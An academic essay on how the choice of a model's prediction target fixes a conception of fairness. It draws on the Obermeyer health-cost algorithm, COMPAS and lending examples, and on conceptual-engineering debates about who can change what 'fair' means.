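An insurer that has chosen predictive parity must still decide whether to compare premiums with the number of claims, their cost, or only the accidents that were the driver's fault. A model's target variable is the recorded quantity that developers train it to predict. In the formulas for equalized odds and predictive parity, it appears as Y, the outcome against which analysts check the predictions. Changing the target can change whether the model counts as fair, even when the formula and the people stay the same.

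Suppose the lender from the opening example has made loans to 50 men and 50 women. It checks whether the men and women it approved turned out to be good borrowers equally often, which is the part of predictive parity it can observe. Forty of the men and 30 of the women never paid more than 30 days late, while 45 of each repaid in full by the end of the loan. If the lender defines good borrowers as those who never paid more than 30 days late, it seems to have approved women too readily and may tighten its standard for them, but if it defines them as those who repaid in full, it has nothing to correct.

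Demographic parity does not depend on the prediction target Y, so checking old decisions against a new target does not change whether they satisfy it. But a lender that retrains its model on the new target will approve different people, which may change each group's approval rate.

### A care program that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used. They had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic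 hospital from 2013 to 2015, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the program, and doctors were asked to consider anyone above the 55th.

The scores were well calibrated on cost. Black patients at the median score later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995, while in the top 5 percent the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were poorly calibrated on health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

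The two results can both be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work and child care, as well as lower trust in the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will reproduce the cost gap and tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one.

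Calibration is the one statistical criterion that Hedden thought might be necessary for fairness. Two people could agree with him and still disagree about whether this algorithm is fair, if one checks its scores against bills and the other against illness.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, and changed only what each predicted. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 percent:

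| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those given highest priority. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have thought the choice of target unimportant, because each model did reasonably well even on the outcomes it was not trained to predict.

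A larger figure from the study, the often-remembered rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, came from a simulation, not from a new target. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This used the patients' actual illnesses, which no model could have known in advance. The 46.5 percent shows how large the disparity was, and the table gives a better idea of what a different target could achieve.

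Doctors, who made the final enrollment decision for many patients, corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores. Giving the places to the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised Black patients' share to 29.2 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to replace the target with an index combining health and cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This result depends on counting chronic conditions, though, and a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. The count may therefore miss illness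 among patients who have trouble getting care.

### Choosing a target as conceptual engineering

Köhler (2025), in *Good classification matters*, argues that conceptual engineering is a core part of data scientists' work. They have to decide how to classify things at every stage, including when they train and evaluate models. Köhler thinks that seeing these decisions as conceptual engineering would help them work out which considerations are relevant and choose more systematically.

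Applied to prediction targets, the argument needs three premises:

1. Words such as "need" and "creditworthy" are open, because ordinary usage does not settle every case.
2. A target makes such a word definite within one system by giving every person a value.
3. The choice between targets answers to purposes, and not only to how people already use the word.

If all three are true, a data scientist who chooses a prediction target is doing much the same thing Carnap did with "fish", even if she thinks she is only choosing a column in a spreadsheet.

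The first premise applies even to loan default. *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives default as a case where translating the problem into numbers is straightforward, and contrasts it with the notion of a good employee. Default is the easier of the two, but the 15 women in the lender's records who paid in full after the due date are good borrowers by one reasonable definition and bad ones by another.

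The hospital case supports the third premise. An insurer that wants to set aside enough money for next year's bills should predict costs, and the algorithm would work well for that. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of target reasonable, since the care program was partly meant to save money. But cost is a poor target when the purpose is to find the sickest patients. This fits Köhler and Veluwenkamp's emphasis on normative functions.

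The philosopher Jennifer Nado proposes that conceptual engineers should work on classification procedures, and a rule for labeling training data is one such procedure. Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, put her proposal into practice by giving a language model a definition, such as the astronomers' revised definition of a planet, and having it sort entries from a public database. The model also generated reasons for its classifications, and Allen found that these could help expose problems with a definition. A data team could test a definition of "creditworthy" on past borrowers in much the same way.

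### How a target can be wrong

The second premise is a problem because a target that makes a word definite within a system may still define it wrongly. Social scientists have a well-developed account of how this happens, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies it to algorithms. Nobody can observe need, risk or teaching ability directly, so researchers operationalize them, inferring them from things they can observe. The inference relies on assumptions, and when these are false, the numbers don't match the concept.

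One of their examples is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which measured monthly income by adding up the wages a claimant received in a fixed one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result. The ordinary concept of monthly income is enough to see the mistake, since the two payments fell in different calendar months.

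Researchers ask several questions about an operationalization's construct validity, which is how well it captures the concept. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarizes Jacobs and Wallach's versions of the first three below, and a fourth concerns the consequences of using the measurements. Medical costs do unevenly as a measure of health need:

- Content validity: does the measure cover every relevant aspect of the concept? Costs leave out illness that nobody treats.
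- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of the concept? Costs do fairly well, because sicker patients generally cost more.
- Discriminant validity: does it also pick up something else? Costs vary with access to care as well as with illness.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use it? The cost-based scores steered help toward healthier patients.

A developer who checked only the second would have found costs acceptable. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a similar mistake in hiring, where an employer who uses past salary to measure employee quality turns existing gender pay gaps into differences in "quality".

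Costs can be an invalid measure of need only if need is something other than costs. Otherwise, the manufacturer could have replied that "need" in its system means next year's costs, and that its scores were therefore well calibrated on need. Few people would accept this reply, so choosing a prediction target cannot by itself settle what need is.

Some researchers nevertheless write as if it did. *AI Operationalism* (Mussgnug 2025) discusses a well-known article in which Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues used mobile phone records to predict "poverty" in Rwanda. They surveyed about 900 phone subscribers about their possessions, built a wealth index from the answers, and trained a model to estimate the index for other subscribers. Averaged by district, the estimates correlated strongly (0.916) with an official survey. But possessions such as cars and televisions change slowly, while a main selling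 point of such models is frequent updates. Mussgnug thinks researchers favor this kind of index mostly because it is freely available and easy to predict from phone records and satellite images.

Mussgnug calls the habit of equating a concept with its measure "AI operationalism", after the physicist Percy Bridgman's view that a concept is just a set of measuring operations. Other critics blame carelessness, but he argues that the habit also serves a strategic function, because "predicting poverty" sounds more useful to a government than "predicting an asset index". He doesn't accuse anyone of a deliberate plan. His evidence is that the habit seems most common where the measure's relevance to policy is most doubtful, and that researchers could easily avoid it by naming the index. Neither point rules out carelessness, since a team that uses whichever index is at hand may also be careless about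 its wording.

Mussgnug's account of the damage doesn't depend on the motive. If "poverty" in a study means whatever the index measures, then a critic who says the index misses the worst kinds of deprivation is talking about a different concept, and the researchers don't have to answer the criticism. Mussgnug allows for explicit, provisional definitions in new fields, where a crude measure may help researchers form a concept, but poverty, need and fairness are not new concepts.

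Köhler's thesis still holds if we treat a target as a proposal about how to apply a concept for some purpose, which others can reject. The concept has to be independent of the target, but it doesn't have to be precise. Almost everyone agrees that two equally sick patients do not differ in need merely because one has no way of getting to the clinic. Clear cases like this are enough to show that a target is wrong, even though unclear cases leave designers some choice about how to apply the concept.

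### Better measurement or a revised concept

When developers change a target, they may be measuring the same concept better or adopting a different conception of it. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure a concept whose meaning is agreed from disputes about which meaning to adopt. They regard the second kind as disputes about values, and they think most arguments over fairness measures are of this kind, although people treat them as mathematical.

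One test is whether everyone involved, if they knew all the facts, would agree that the new target comes closer to what they were trying to record. If they would, the change is an improvement in measurement. If they would still disagree, it involves a choice of conception.

By this test, moving from costs to illness was mostly an improvement in measurement. The algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, and anyone who knew how sick each patient was would see that predicting costs had missed many of them. The choice between the last two rows of the table is different. One patient might have six chronic conditions that extra nursing would do little to improve, while another has only badly controlled diabetes but will probably end up in the hospital unless someone helps her manage it. Two doctors who know everything about both patients may still disagree about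 who needs the program more, because one defines need as the burden of illness and the other as the capacity to benefit.

COMPAS raises both issues. Its makers define reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Arrests of innocent people and crimes that never lead to an arrest are measurement errors, and they matter for fairness if police watch one group more closely. The error rates in the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe could be different if analysts knew who had actually reoffended. But even a court that knew exactly who had committed which crimes would still have to decide whether shoplifting should count the same as armed robbery when choosing whom to detain.

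The test is hard to apply because nobody has all the facts, and one change can both improve a measurement and revise what is being measured. The manufacturer's combined index measured illness better than costs alone did, but it also gave some weight to saving money. Developers can at least ask what would persuade them that a new target was a mistake. If more data would, they are probably trying to measure the same thing more accurately, but if only an argument about the program's purpose would, they have changed what they are measuring and should explain why.

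### How data scientists choose targets

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about targets they had chosen in past projects. They also gave each a hypothetical task, such as choosing how to predict which students were academically at risk. Measurement textbooks recommend defining a concept first and then collecting data to fit it. The interviewees mostly started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. The researchers compare this to bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand.

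The interviewees balanced five criteria, which did not include fairness. They wanted a target that was valid, that a model could predict well, that was simple enough to explain and maintain, that would work in other places, and that did not take too many resources to record. They were stricter about some criteria than others. One would not go ahead with a project unless the model scored at least 0.7 on a standard scale of predictive performance, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nobody had a comparable cutoff for validity, which is harder to reduce to a number, and several accepted flaws in it when the stakes seemed low.

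When a target failed on some criterion, data scientists often swapped it for another. One wanted to predict health complications from diabetes and began with heart disease. Heart disease proved hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the available test results. A patient with a failing heart and healthy kidneys had a complication under the first target but not under the second. The project was meant to demonstrate a new method, and the data scientist would have been more cautious in a clinic. Still, the meaning of "complications" changed because of what a model could predict, which has nothing to do with what patients or doctors need the word to mean.

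Others built a target from several variables. One measured students' "academic work ethic" as the gap between their school grades and the grades predicted from their test scores. Students with lower grades than predicted counted as having a poor work ethic. The measure had some support, since it matched how long students later stayed in college, and those who scored badly seemed more willing to copy homework. But a student who does well on tests and gets mediocre grades because she works every evening to support her family would also score badly. If a college used the measure for admissions, checking error rates against it would not reveal the problem, because the records would list her as a student with a poor work ethic.

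Composing a target from several variables comes close to constructing a new concept, and it can capture more of what people care about than any single variable. But a composite can be hard to defend to colleagues. One interviewee gave up a composite measure of student engagement because engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever it contradicted their views.

Some interviewees took great care. One worked with a veterinarian to define diseases in animal records, checking for misclassified cases and revising the definition 20 or 30 times. Another abandoned a model for detecting celiac disease because the only patients with test results were those who already looked sick to their doctors. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that data scientists do think about validity, though seldom in those terms, and offer this as a correction to Mussgnug's earlier argument that prediction tends to push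 such questions aside. Their sample was small, came from their own professional networks, and relied largely on people's memories of their projects, so it shows that careful work happens but not how common it is. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that purposes alone usually decide the target, so Köhler's third premise is better read as a standard for choosing the target than as a description of how it is chosen.

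Gala and colleagues built a tool, FairTargetSim, to show the consequences of choosing a prediction target. Users imagine they are building a hiring algorithm and define a good employee twice, each time using sliders to set the importance of five traits: memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and self-restraint. The tool applies the weights to real people's scores on cognitive tests, labels 100 people drawn from the top 15 percent as good employees, and trains a model on each definition. Users can then compare the gender, age, education and nationality of the people each model selects, along with measures such as true and false positive rates.

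The developers report that different definitions often produce major differences in both. This is a demonstration rather than an experiment. The tool draws the 100 people at random, so some of the difference between two models may be due to chance. A user could check this by entering the same weights twice. The data don't record anyone's job performance, so the tool cannot show that one definition of a good employee is more valid than another. The developers leave it to future studies to test whether using the tool changes how people think about or build algorithms. A user might also move the sliders until the charts look balanced, which would make the outcome more equal without making the definition more defensible.

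### The conception nobody chose

Suppose the lender wants to take no position on fairness and asks its data team only for an accurate model. The team still has to choose an outcome to predict and a cutoff for approval. If the outcome is never paying more than 30 days late, the lender will treat two applicants with the same predicted chance of doing so alike, however else they differ. Bothmann and colleagues would leave it to society to decide what makes people equal for a given task, but here the data team has decided it by choosing to predict late payment.

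A deployed model sets a standard in practice, which fits some conceptions of fairness and conflicts with others. In this sense, the claim that every deployed model fixes a conception of fairness seems right, even if the standard sometimes fits more than one. The standard applies without anyone having to believe in it, even if a conception is strictly something people hold and not a by-product of a technical choice. Nobody at the algorithm's manufacturer has to have believed that patients who cost less need less help, but hospitals gave out places largely as if someone had. A lottery would also set a standard, since it treats all applicants as equally deserving.

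The people who use a model can reduce its influence. If loan officers ignored the scores, the standard would be whatever the officers applied. But in the hospital study, doctors were free to depart from the scores for most patients, and the results hardly changed.

By choosing what to predict, the lender has adopted an idea of fairness, perhaps without noticing, but it has not improved on anyone's. If its team chose late payments because those records were the easiest to get, the model will rate women who pay late but in full as worse borrowers, and the lender may refuse similar women in the future even though no one has argued that it should.

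## Whether a new measure can change what people mean by fairness

Suppose the lender's team decides what fairness should achieve for people who apply for small personal loans, picks a prediction target to match, and builds a measure it can defend against the existing ones. The revised concept still needs uptake, which means adoption by the people meant to use it. Data scientists at rival banks might adopt it within a year if it solves a problem they have. Borrowers, judges and journalists have called things fair and unfair since childhood, and most of them may never hear of the measure. Uptake among data scientists is therefore weak evidence that the public will follow.

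### Whether anyone controls what words mean

Cappelen doubts that anyone can steer such changes. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he argues that engineering a concept means changing the meaning of a word, and that a word's meaning depends on many overlapping facts, some of them external to people's minds. What "fair" means may depend on how courts, parents and referees use it, and on what earlier generations used it for. No formula can derive a meaning from such facts. A lender that defines "fair" in its annual report adds one more use to millions, and cannot tell what difference this will make. Cappelen concludes that people have "little or no control" over changes in meaning and seldom understand why a particular change happened.

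*Inscrutability and Its Discontents* (2020) rejects Cappelen's claim that what words refer to is inscrutable, and argues that his most radical conclusions about conceptual engineering lose their support without it. In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* (2024), Rudolph, Shech and Tamir also point to a deliberate change they consider successful, the campaign to extend the concept of rape to include sexual assault by a husband or wife. Cappelen could accept this example, since he accepts that meanings change and denies only that people control them. Activists argued for the revision in both the nineteenth and the twentieth centuries, which suggests that a bank trying to change what people mean by fairness could wait a long time.

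Veluwenkamp's reply is to build the concept into an artifact, which doesn't require changing the language. Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, describes how Veluwenkamp's *Impactful Conceptual Engineering* (2025) does this for self-driving cars. The prevailing conception is operational control, the causal influence that Sparrow requires over autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp thinks the concept of control functions here to reduce the risk people impose on others and to let us hold the right people responsible. A car designed around causal influence alone serves both functions badly. He proposes "meaningful human control", which requires that the car respond to a person's reasons and that its designers make its actions traceable to that person. If a manufacturer builds cars to this specification, the concept affects everyone on the road, even if no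 passenger uses the word "control" differently.

The lender can do the same if someone persuades its engineers to train the model to approve creditworthy women as often as creditworthy men. Applicants will then feel the effects whatever they mean by "fair". This is a good answer to Cappelen for anyone who wants to construct a conception for a limited use, but it doesn't help someone who wants to change the shared concept, because it leaves public usage as it is.

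### What engineers need before they adopt a concept

Persuading engineers may be fairly easy. In *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning* (forthcoming in *Synthese*), Grote and Huang think that a few influential articles or a revised textbook definition can be enough to spread a new concept among machine learning researchers. They set two main conditions. First, the new concept has to resemble the old one, applying to roughly the same things and keeping the features the community regards as central. Beigang's matched criteria meet this condition well, since they keep two familiar measures and change only the groups they compare. Second, engineers have to be able to operationalize the concept, because they are unlikely to use an idea they can neither formalize nor test.

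Grote and Huang's clearest example of a successful redefinition is that of intelligence. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He argued that skill at a single task is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data can make a system as skilled at the task as they like. He also created a benchmark of problems that were easy for people but hard for the machines of the time, which later became the basis of a million-dollar competition. Grote and Huang credit the benchmark with spreading his definition, though they warn that having a benchmark doesn't guarantee that people will adopt a definition.

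They describe an account of fairness by Babic and Johnson King (2025) that engineers could adopt. Most fairness measures compare what happens to groups, but Babic and Johnson King look at the threshold a decision-maker applies to each group, such as the chance of repayment a lender requires before approving a loan.

A lender may never have written down its thresholds, so an auditor has to infer them from its decisions. Suppose the lender requires everyone to have at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. Most of the men who meet this threshold have a 95 percent chance, and most of the women who meet it have an 85 percent chance. Approved women will then default more often than approved men, and an auditor who compared only default rates would wrongly conclude that the lender had set a lower threshold for women. To avoid this mistake, Simoiu and colleagues (2017) estimate the thresholds and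 the spread of risk within each group together, and Gaebler and Goel (2025) offer a simpler test of whether the thresholds differ. These tests make the account usable in principle, but they don't show that lenders use it. Equal thresholds also don't protect borrowers from biased estimates. If the model understates the chances of women who have worked part-time, the lender can hold them to the same 80 percent threshold as everyone else and still turn away good borrowers.

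Intersectional fairness does much worse on the second condition. Its advocates point out that the disadvantages a Black woman faces can be more than the sum of those from being Black and those from being a woman, so auditors should examine combinations of traits. The number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no trait. Ten such traits divide people into 1,024 groups, so a lender with records of 10,000 applicants would have an average of fewer than ten people per group.

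Under the lender's value hierarchy, approval rates for women and men who would repay could differ by at most three percentage points. If the true rates are around 90 percent, an analyst needs about 770 people who would repay in each group to estimate the gap between two groups to within three points either way, with 95 percent confidence. That comes to 1,540 records for women and men, but nearly 800,000 for all 1,024 groups, and many more if some groups are rare.

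Some statistical methods relax the requirement as groups get smaller. Himmelreich and colleagues (2024) object that this lowers the standard of fairness for small groups, which are often those society already treats worst. They propose testing whether every group receives some minimum standard of treatment. With a minimum of 70 percent, a lender would pass if it approved 72 percent of the creditworthy people in one group and 95 percent in another. Grote and Huang see a trade-off between the concept of fairness that is politically desirable and the one that engineers can implement. This trade-off affects groups unequally, since a demanding concept of fairness is hardest to adopt for the people about whom lenders have the fewest records.

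A concept from machine learning can also reach regulators. Grote and Huang's example is differential privacy, which limits how much the published results of an analysis can depend on any one person's record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, M the method of analysis, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

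In differential privacy, if ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including your record makes any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. Companies and governments have adopted the concept partly because ε and δ give them specific numbers to negotiate over.

A new measure is less likely to change what people mean by fairness in this way. European Union discrimination law is deliberately general so that member states can adapt it to their own circumstances, and Grote and Huang doubt that a precise metric can capture the contextual factors that matter to legal compliance. It is doubtful that even the public meaning of privacy has changed. Grote and Huang observe that people now worry about outsiders inferring personal details from published statistics, as well as about hackers breaking into databases, but people can learn of a new threat to their privacy without changing what they mean by the word.

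### Generic and specific concepts

Van de Poel uses the distinction between specific and generic concepts to explain why some concepts are much easier to engineer than others. A specific concept is made for a limited use and has a clearly stated function, while a generic concept belongs to many practices and serves many purposes. Control, for instance, is generic. Engineers have the specific concept of closed-loop control, in which a system such as a thermostat adjusts itself in response to its own results, while political theorists have several concepts of democratic control. The distinction is a matter of degree, and one word can express concepts of both kinds.

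Fairness fits van de Poel's description of a generic concept very well, although he does not analyze fairness, so applying his distinction to it is an inference. People talk about fair trials, wages, fights and shares. They also talk about fair coins, for which statisticians have an exact specific concept, a coin with a 50 percent chance of landing heads. That concept has not required anyone to revise the idea of a fair wage.

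He gives several reasons why designers can redesign specific concepts but not generic ones. Designers can ask whether a revised specific concept serves its function better, but a generic concept has too many functions for that. Even within lending, fairness had three competing functions. A function that also covered trials, wages and games would have to be something like the social harmony that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose, which was too vague to select a measure even for insurance.

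According to Van de Poel, a designer who lists all the functions and treats each as a requirement assumes that a generic concept can be isolated from the concepts around it. The designer of a toaster can take the electricity supply as given, and the designer of a specific concept can hold the neighboring concepts fixed, but redefining fairness would change the neighboring concepts too. Suppose everybody came to use "fair" to mean equal approval rates. A woman whom a loan officer refused out of personal dislike could no longer call the refusal unfair, as long as the bank's approval rates were equal. She would still resent it and expect an apology, so people would have to find another word for her complaint or change their ideas about when resentment is justified.

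His argument from control is closer to Cappelen's, but narrower. Specialists often introduce a specific concept by defining it and have some influence over how their colleagues use it, as astronomers had when they redefined "planet". The meaning of a generic concept like fairness, however, is largely tacit. Most people who use "fair" correctly would struggle to define it, and no profession oversees its use. Van de Poel also asks who would have the authority to redesign a word that belongs to everyone, a problem that would remain even if somebody had the power to do it.

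Van de Poel's main example is brain death. The Harvard committee that proposed the concept answered two practical questions, how to treat comatose patients on ventilators and when surgeons could take their organs for transplants, without working out a general account of life or death. Doctors had earlier put the general question to Pope Pius XII, who referred it back to the medical profession in 1957. Van de Poel thinks the new concept succeeded because the committee separated it from that larger question. Marchiori and Kevin Scharp instead see the episode as a change in the concept of death itself. Van de Poel replies that the committee explicitly avoided redefining death. He adds that the new concept and its consequences for treatment quickly won wide acceptance, while people who took the report as a redefinition of death were less enthusiastic.

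The theory's weakness is that it is hard to refute. The revision of "rape" looks like a deliberate and successful change to a concept in general use. Van de Poel could reply that the concept is fairly specific, because it names a crime, or that the campaigners were taking part in politics rather than designing a concept. Both replies are reasonable, but if he can always make them, no successful change could count against his theory. The individual arguments are more useful than the general claim, because a designer can check whether a proposed concept has a clear function and whether it can change without disturbing related concepts.

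### Rival conceptions or separate concepts

Van de Poel's distinction between conceptions and specific concepts is also relevant to the conflict between fairness measures. Two conceptions of the same concept are usually rivals, so accepting one means rejecting the other. Specific concepts can coexist because they serve different purposes. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity could be conceptions of fairness or specific concepts, depending on what people claim for them.

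In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe treated their measures as rival conceptions of fairness, since each took its own as the test of whether the scores were biased. Suppose both had used narrower terms, such as "error balance" for equal error rates and "score reliability" for equal accuracy among people with the same rating. They could then have agreed that COMPAS had roughly reliable scores and badly unbalanced errors, since both can be true at once. A defendant has reason to ask how likely the program is to label harmless people like him dangerous, and a judge has reason to ask how much a high score should worry her.

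This clarifies the dispute without settling it. "Fast" and "cheap to run" are compatible concepts, but someone buying a car may have to choose between them. Similarly, a court can have both concepts of accuracy but no program that does well on both. The court must still decide which failure matters more, and people will use the generic concept again when they ask whether its decision is fair.

Nado has suggested that a concept with many roles may fill none of them well, and that several custom-made concepts might serve people better. On this view, we could keep the measures and drop "fair". Van de Poel accepts that specific concepts are useful but thinks people also need generic ones to deal with new situations and see connections between practices. If the lender starts setting interest rates by how quickly applicants type, nobody will have a measure ready, but anyone can ask whether the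 practice is fair. The measures are therefore best regarded as specific concepts that help people argue about fairness, and they become rivals when someone presents one of them as the whole of fairness.

### Changing the shared concept indirectly

Van de Poel thinks that generic concepts can change and that people can intervene in the larger network of concepts and practices, much as a city can improve its transport system without being able to design the whole of it. He follows Mark Pinder in suggesting that Haslanger's definitions of gender and race work best as tools for such interventions. She has not made everyone use the words as she defines them, but if her aim was to jolt people into noticing injustices, she may have succeeded, and their concepts may shift later as a result. Design could also change the concept of fairness as a side effect, so it matters what makes ordinary concepts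 change.

One view in psychology suggests that the world has to change before people's concepts do. Neufeld (2024), in *Engineering Social Concepts*, traces this view to Eleanor Rosch's work on how people sort things into categories. According to Rosch, concepts give people as much information as possible for little effort by reflecting which features go together in experience. In Neufeld's example, if campaigners persuade people to associate pit bulls with friendliness but the news keeps pairing the dogs with attacks, the old association will soon return.

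Neufeld argues that this account is incomplete, because concepts also contain beliefs about causes. One person thinks pit bulls are naturally aggressive, while another thinks they are naturally friendly but made dangerous by irresponsible owners. Both expect the same number of attacks, so news of attacks does not push the second person back toward the first person's view. But the first is likely to support a ban on the breed, and the second to support rules for owners. Campaigners can bring people around to the second view by showing them how dogs of different breeds behave when they have similar owners. Neufeld adds that changing the world may not be enough either, because someone who believes men are naturally more brilliant can attribute women's growing academic success to hard work. Experiments with children and adults support her claim that people can learn to explain differences between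 groups by the groups' circumstances, though this falls short of changing the default assumptions of a whole population.

A lender could apply her advice to beliefs about borrowers. If women default more often than men, some people will blame women's character, and others will blame low pay and past loan refusals that kept women from building savings. The lender could publish default rates for women and men with similar incomes and savings. If those rates were about the same, more people might see the refusals as unfair. But they would have changed their minds about women borrowers, and could still mean the same thing by "fair" as before.

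Experience may correct people's idea of fairness less than it corrects their idea of pit bulls. A pit bull can bite someone whatever the newspapers say about it. Hardly any comparable event corrects a person who has learned to associate "fair" with a small gap in approval rates, because most of what she knows about fairness comes from hearing what other people call fair. If banks, regulators and software all used the word for one statistic, they would change the evidence from which people learn its meaning. This is speculation, but the shared concept could be easier to change, and to damage, than Rosch's principles imply.

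Rudolph and colleagues think language models could produce this kind of change. They focus on prototypes, the features people associate with a typical member of a category. About 85 percent of American nurses were women in 2017. A model that wrote about nurses as women 95 percent of the time would misrepresent the facts, but developers might also want to correct a model that matched the 85 percent, since social conditions produced that figure. Rudolph and colleagues see such corrections as a tool for conceptual engineering, because people who read enough of the corrected text may come to picture nurses differently. They think Neufeld's work on causes complements theirs, but they are less pessimistic than she is about changing typical features directly.

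They acknowledge that changing a model's output does not automatically change anyone's concepts. They predict an effect on readers, based on research into how groups appear in the media and on how quickly people have taken up language models, but they did not test this prediction. Neufeld's worry applies here too, since even if a chatbot writes about male and female nurses equally often, people will still see hospitals where most nurses are women. Even so, if chatbots regularly illustrated unfair lending with a pattern of refusals across thousands of applicants instead of a single bigoted loan officer, people's typical example of unfairness might gradually change.

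A system might also change concepts without anyone intending it. In a conference abstract, Wang (2026) argues that some models construct new concepts of social groups when they make predictions, and that these can replace people's own. The abstract includes no data, but Grote and Huang have a similar worry about "equality of opportunity", an important phrase in discussions of fairness. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave that name to equal true positive rates, which the lender's error-free model achieves.

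Rawls's fair equality of opportunity requires much more. If fewer women can repay because earlier lenders refused them the loans they needed to start businesses, the model can satisfy the measure while opportunity remains unequal in Rawls's sense. Grote and Huang fear that once developers make the measure their target, it will replace the richer idea and push considerations of justice aside, but they do not show that this has happened. If it did happen, technical work would have changed a shared concept, but hardly in the way conceptual engineers hope, because nobody would have judged the new concept to be better.

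Studies of lay people's judgments have so far shown little sign of a change in either direction. In *I think this is fair* and in Luo and colleagues' study, lay people chose or devised their own measures of fair credit. Neither study was designed to test whether using a system changes what people mean by "fair". Such a test would need at least to compare the same people's judgments before and after they used the system, or the judgments of similar people who had and hadn't used it.

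To run such an experiment, the lender could spend a year sending half its customers a report on its "fairness score", based on equal approval rates, and sending the other half the same figures under the name "approval gap". It could then ask both groups about cases that weren't in the reports, such as a landlord who accepts equal shares of women and men but turns one woman away out of spite. If the first group called the landlord fair more often, and still did so months later, the score would have changed how they used the word outside lending. If the groups differed only when they talked about the lender, the first group would just have learned what the lender means by the word.

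## Who may decide what fairness means

Even if such an experiment showed that a score can change how customers use the word "fair", the customers could still ask why a lender should get to change it. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, calls this the authority problem. People who promote a new or revised concept owe its intended users a reason to let it guide their thought and conduct. A refused applicant can understand and even calculate the lender's fairness score without seeing why a good score should matter to her, just as an ethnographer can know exactly what the Sabbath forbids without keeping it.

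Conceptual engineers often recommend a concept because it is more precise or consistent than the old one. Queloz thinks these qualities give a concept authority only where people already want them, as they do in formal logic. He borrows Wittgenstein's analogy that someone who needs to cut bread will not be grateful for a razor blade just because it is sharper. He thinks a concept gets its authority from serving the concerns its users already have, and that a new definition does not change those concerns.

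### Disputes that a definition cannot end

Queloz's main example is a debate about liberty. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that it could not conflict with equality. He equated it with the liberty people have a right to, so that a just law takes no liberty from anyone, even those it restricts. Bernard Williams replied that people care about liberty mainly because they do not want to be in someone else's power, and a just law can still leave them in that position. Telling them to revise their definition, he wrote, is hardly "prudent, or citizenly, or respectful of their experience". Queloz adds that democracy depends on the consent of those who lose political decisions, which depends partly on what others can say to them.

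The lender could be in Dworkin's position. Suppose it equalizes approval rates by refusing 20 men who would repay. If "fair" means equal approval rates, these men have no grounds to call the policy unfair. A lender that keeps the wider concept of fairness can admit that the policy is unfair to them in one respect and explain why it accepts that unfairness. The men may reject the explanation, but it addresses their complaint.

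In the 1950s, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts such as art and democracy as essentially contested. People use such a concept to praise an achievement with several parts, and they reasonably disagree about which parts matter most. Gallie thought that each side could have good reasons for its view, but that argument could not settle the dispute. Mulligan and colleagues suggest that some of the values computer scientists try to build into systems are contested in this way. Fairness is a good candidate, since people who call a loan decision fair may be praising its accuracy, its procedure or its effects. Some uses of the word are not in dispute, however, and hardly anyone would defend a bank that charged a customer double because of a loan officer's grudge.

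Van de Poel's fourth argument against redesigning generic concepts such as fairness is that if a concept is essentially contested, it may be a mistake even to aim for a version that everyone accepts. He thinks the disagreement then belongs in politics. He also argues that nobody controls what such words mean, but the fourth argument would apply even if a designer could change their meaning.

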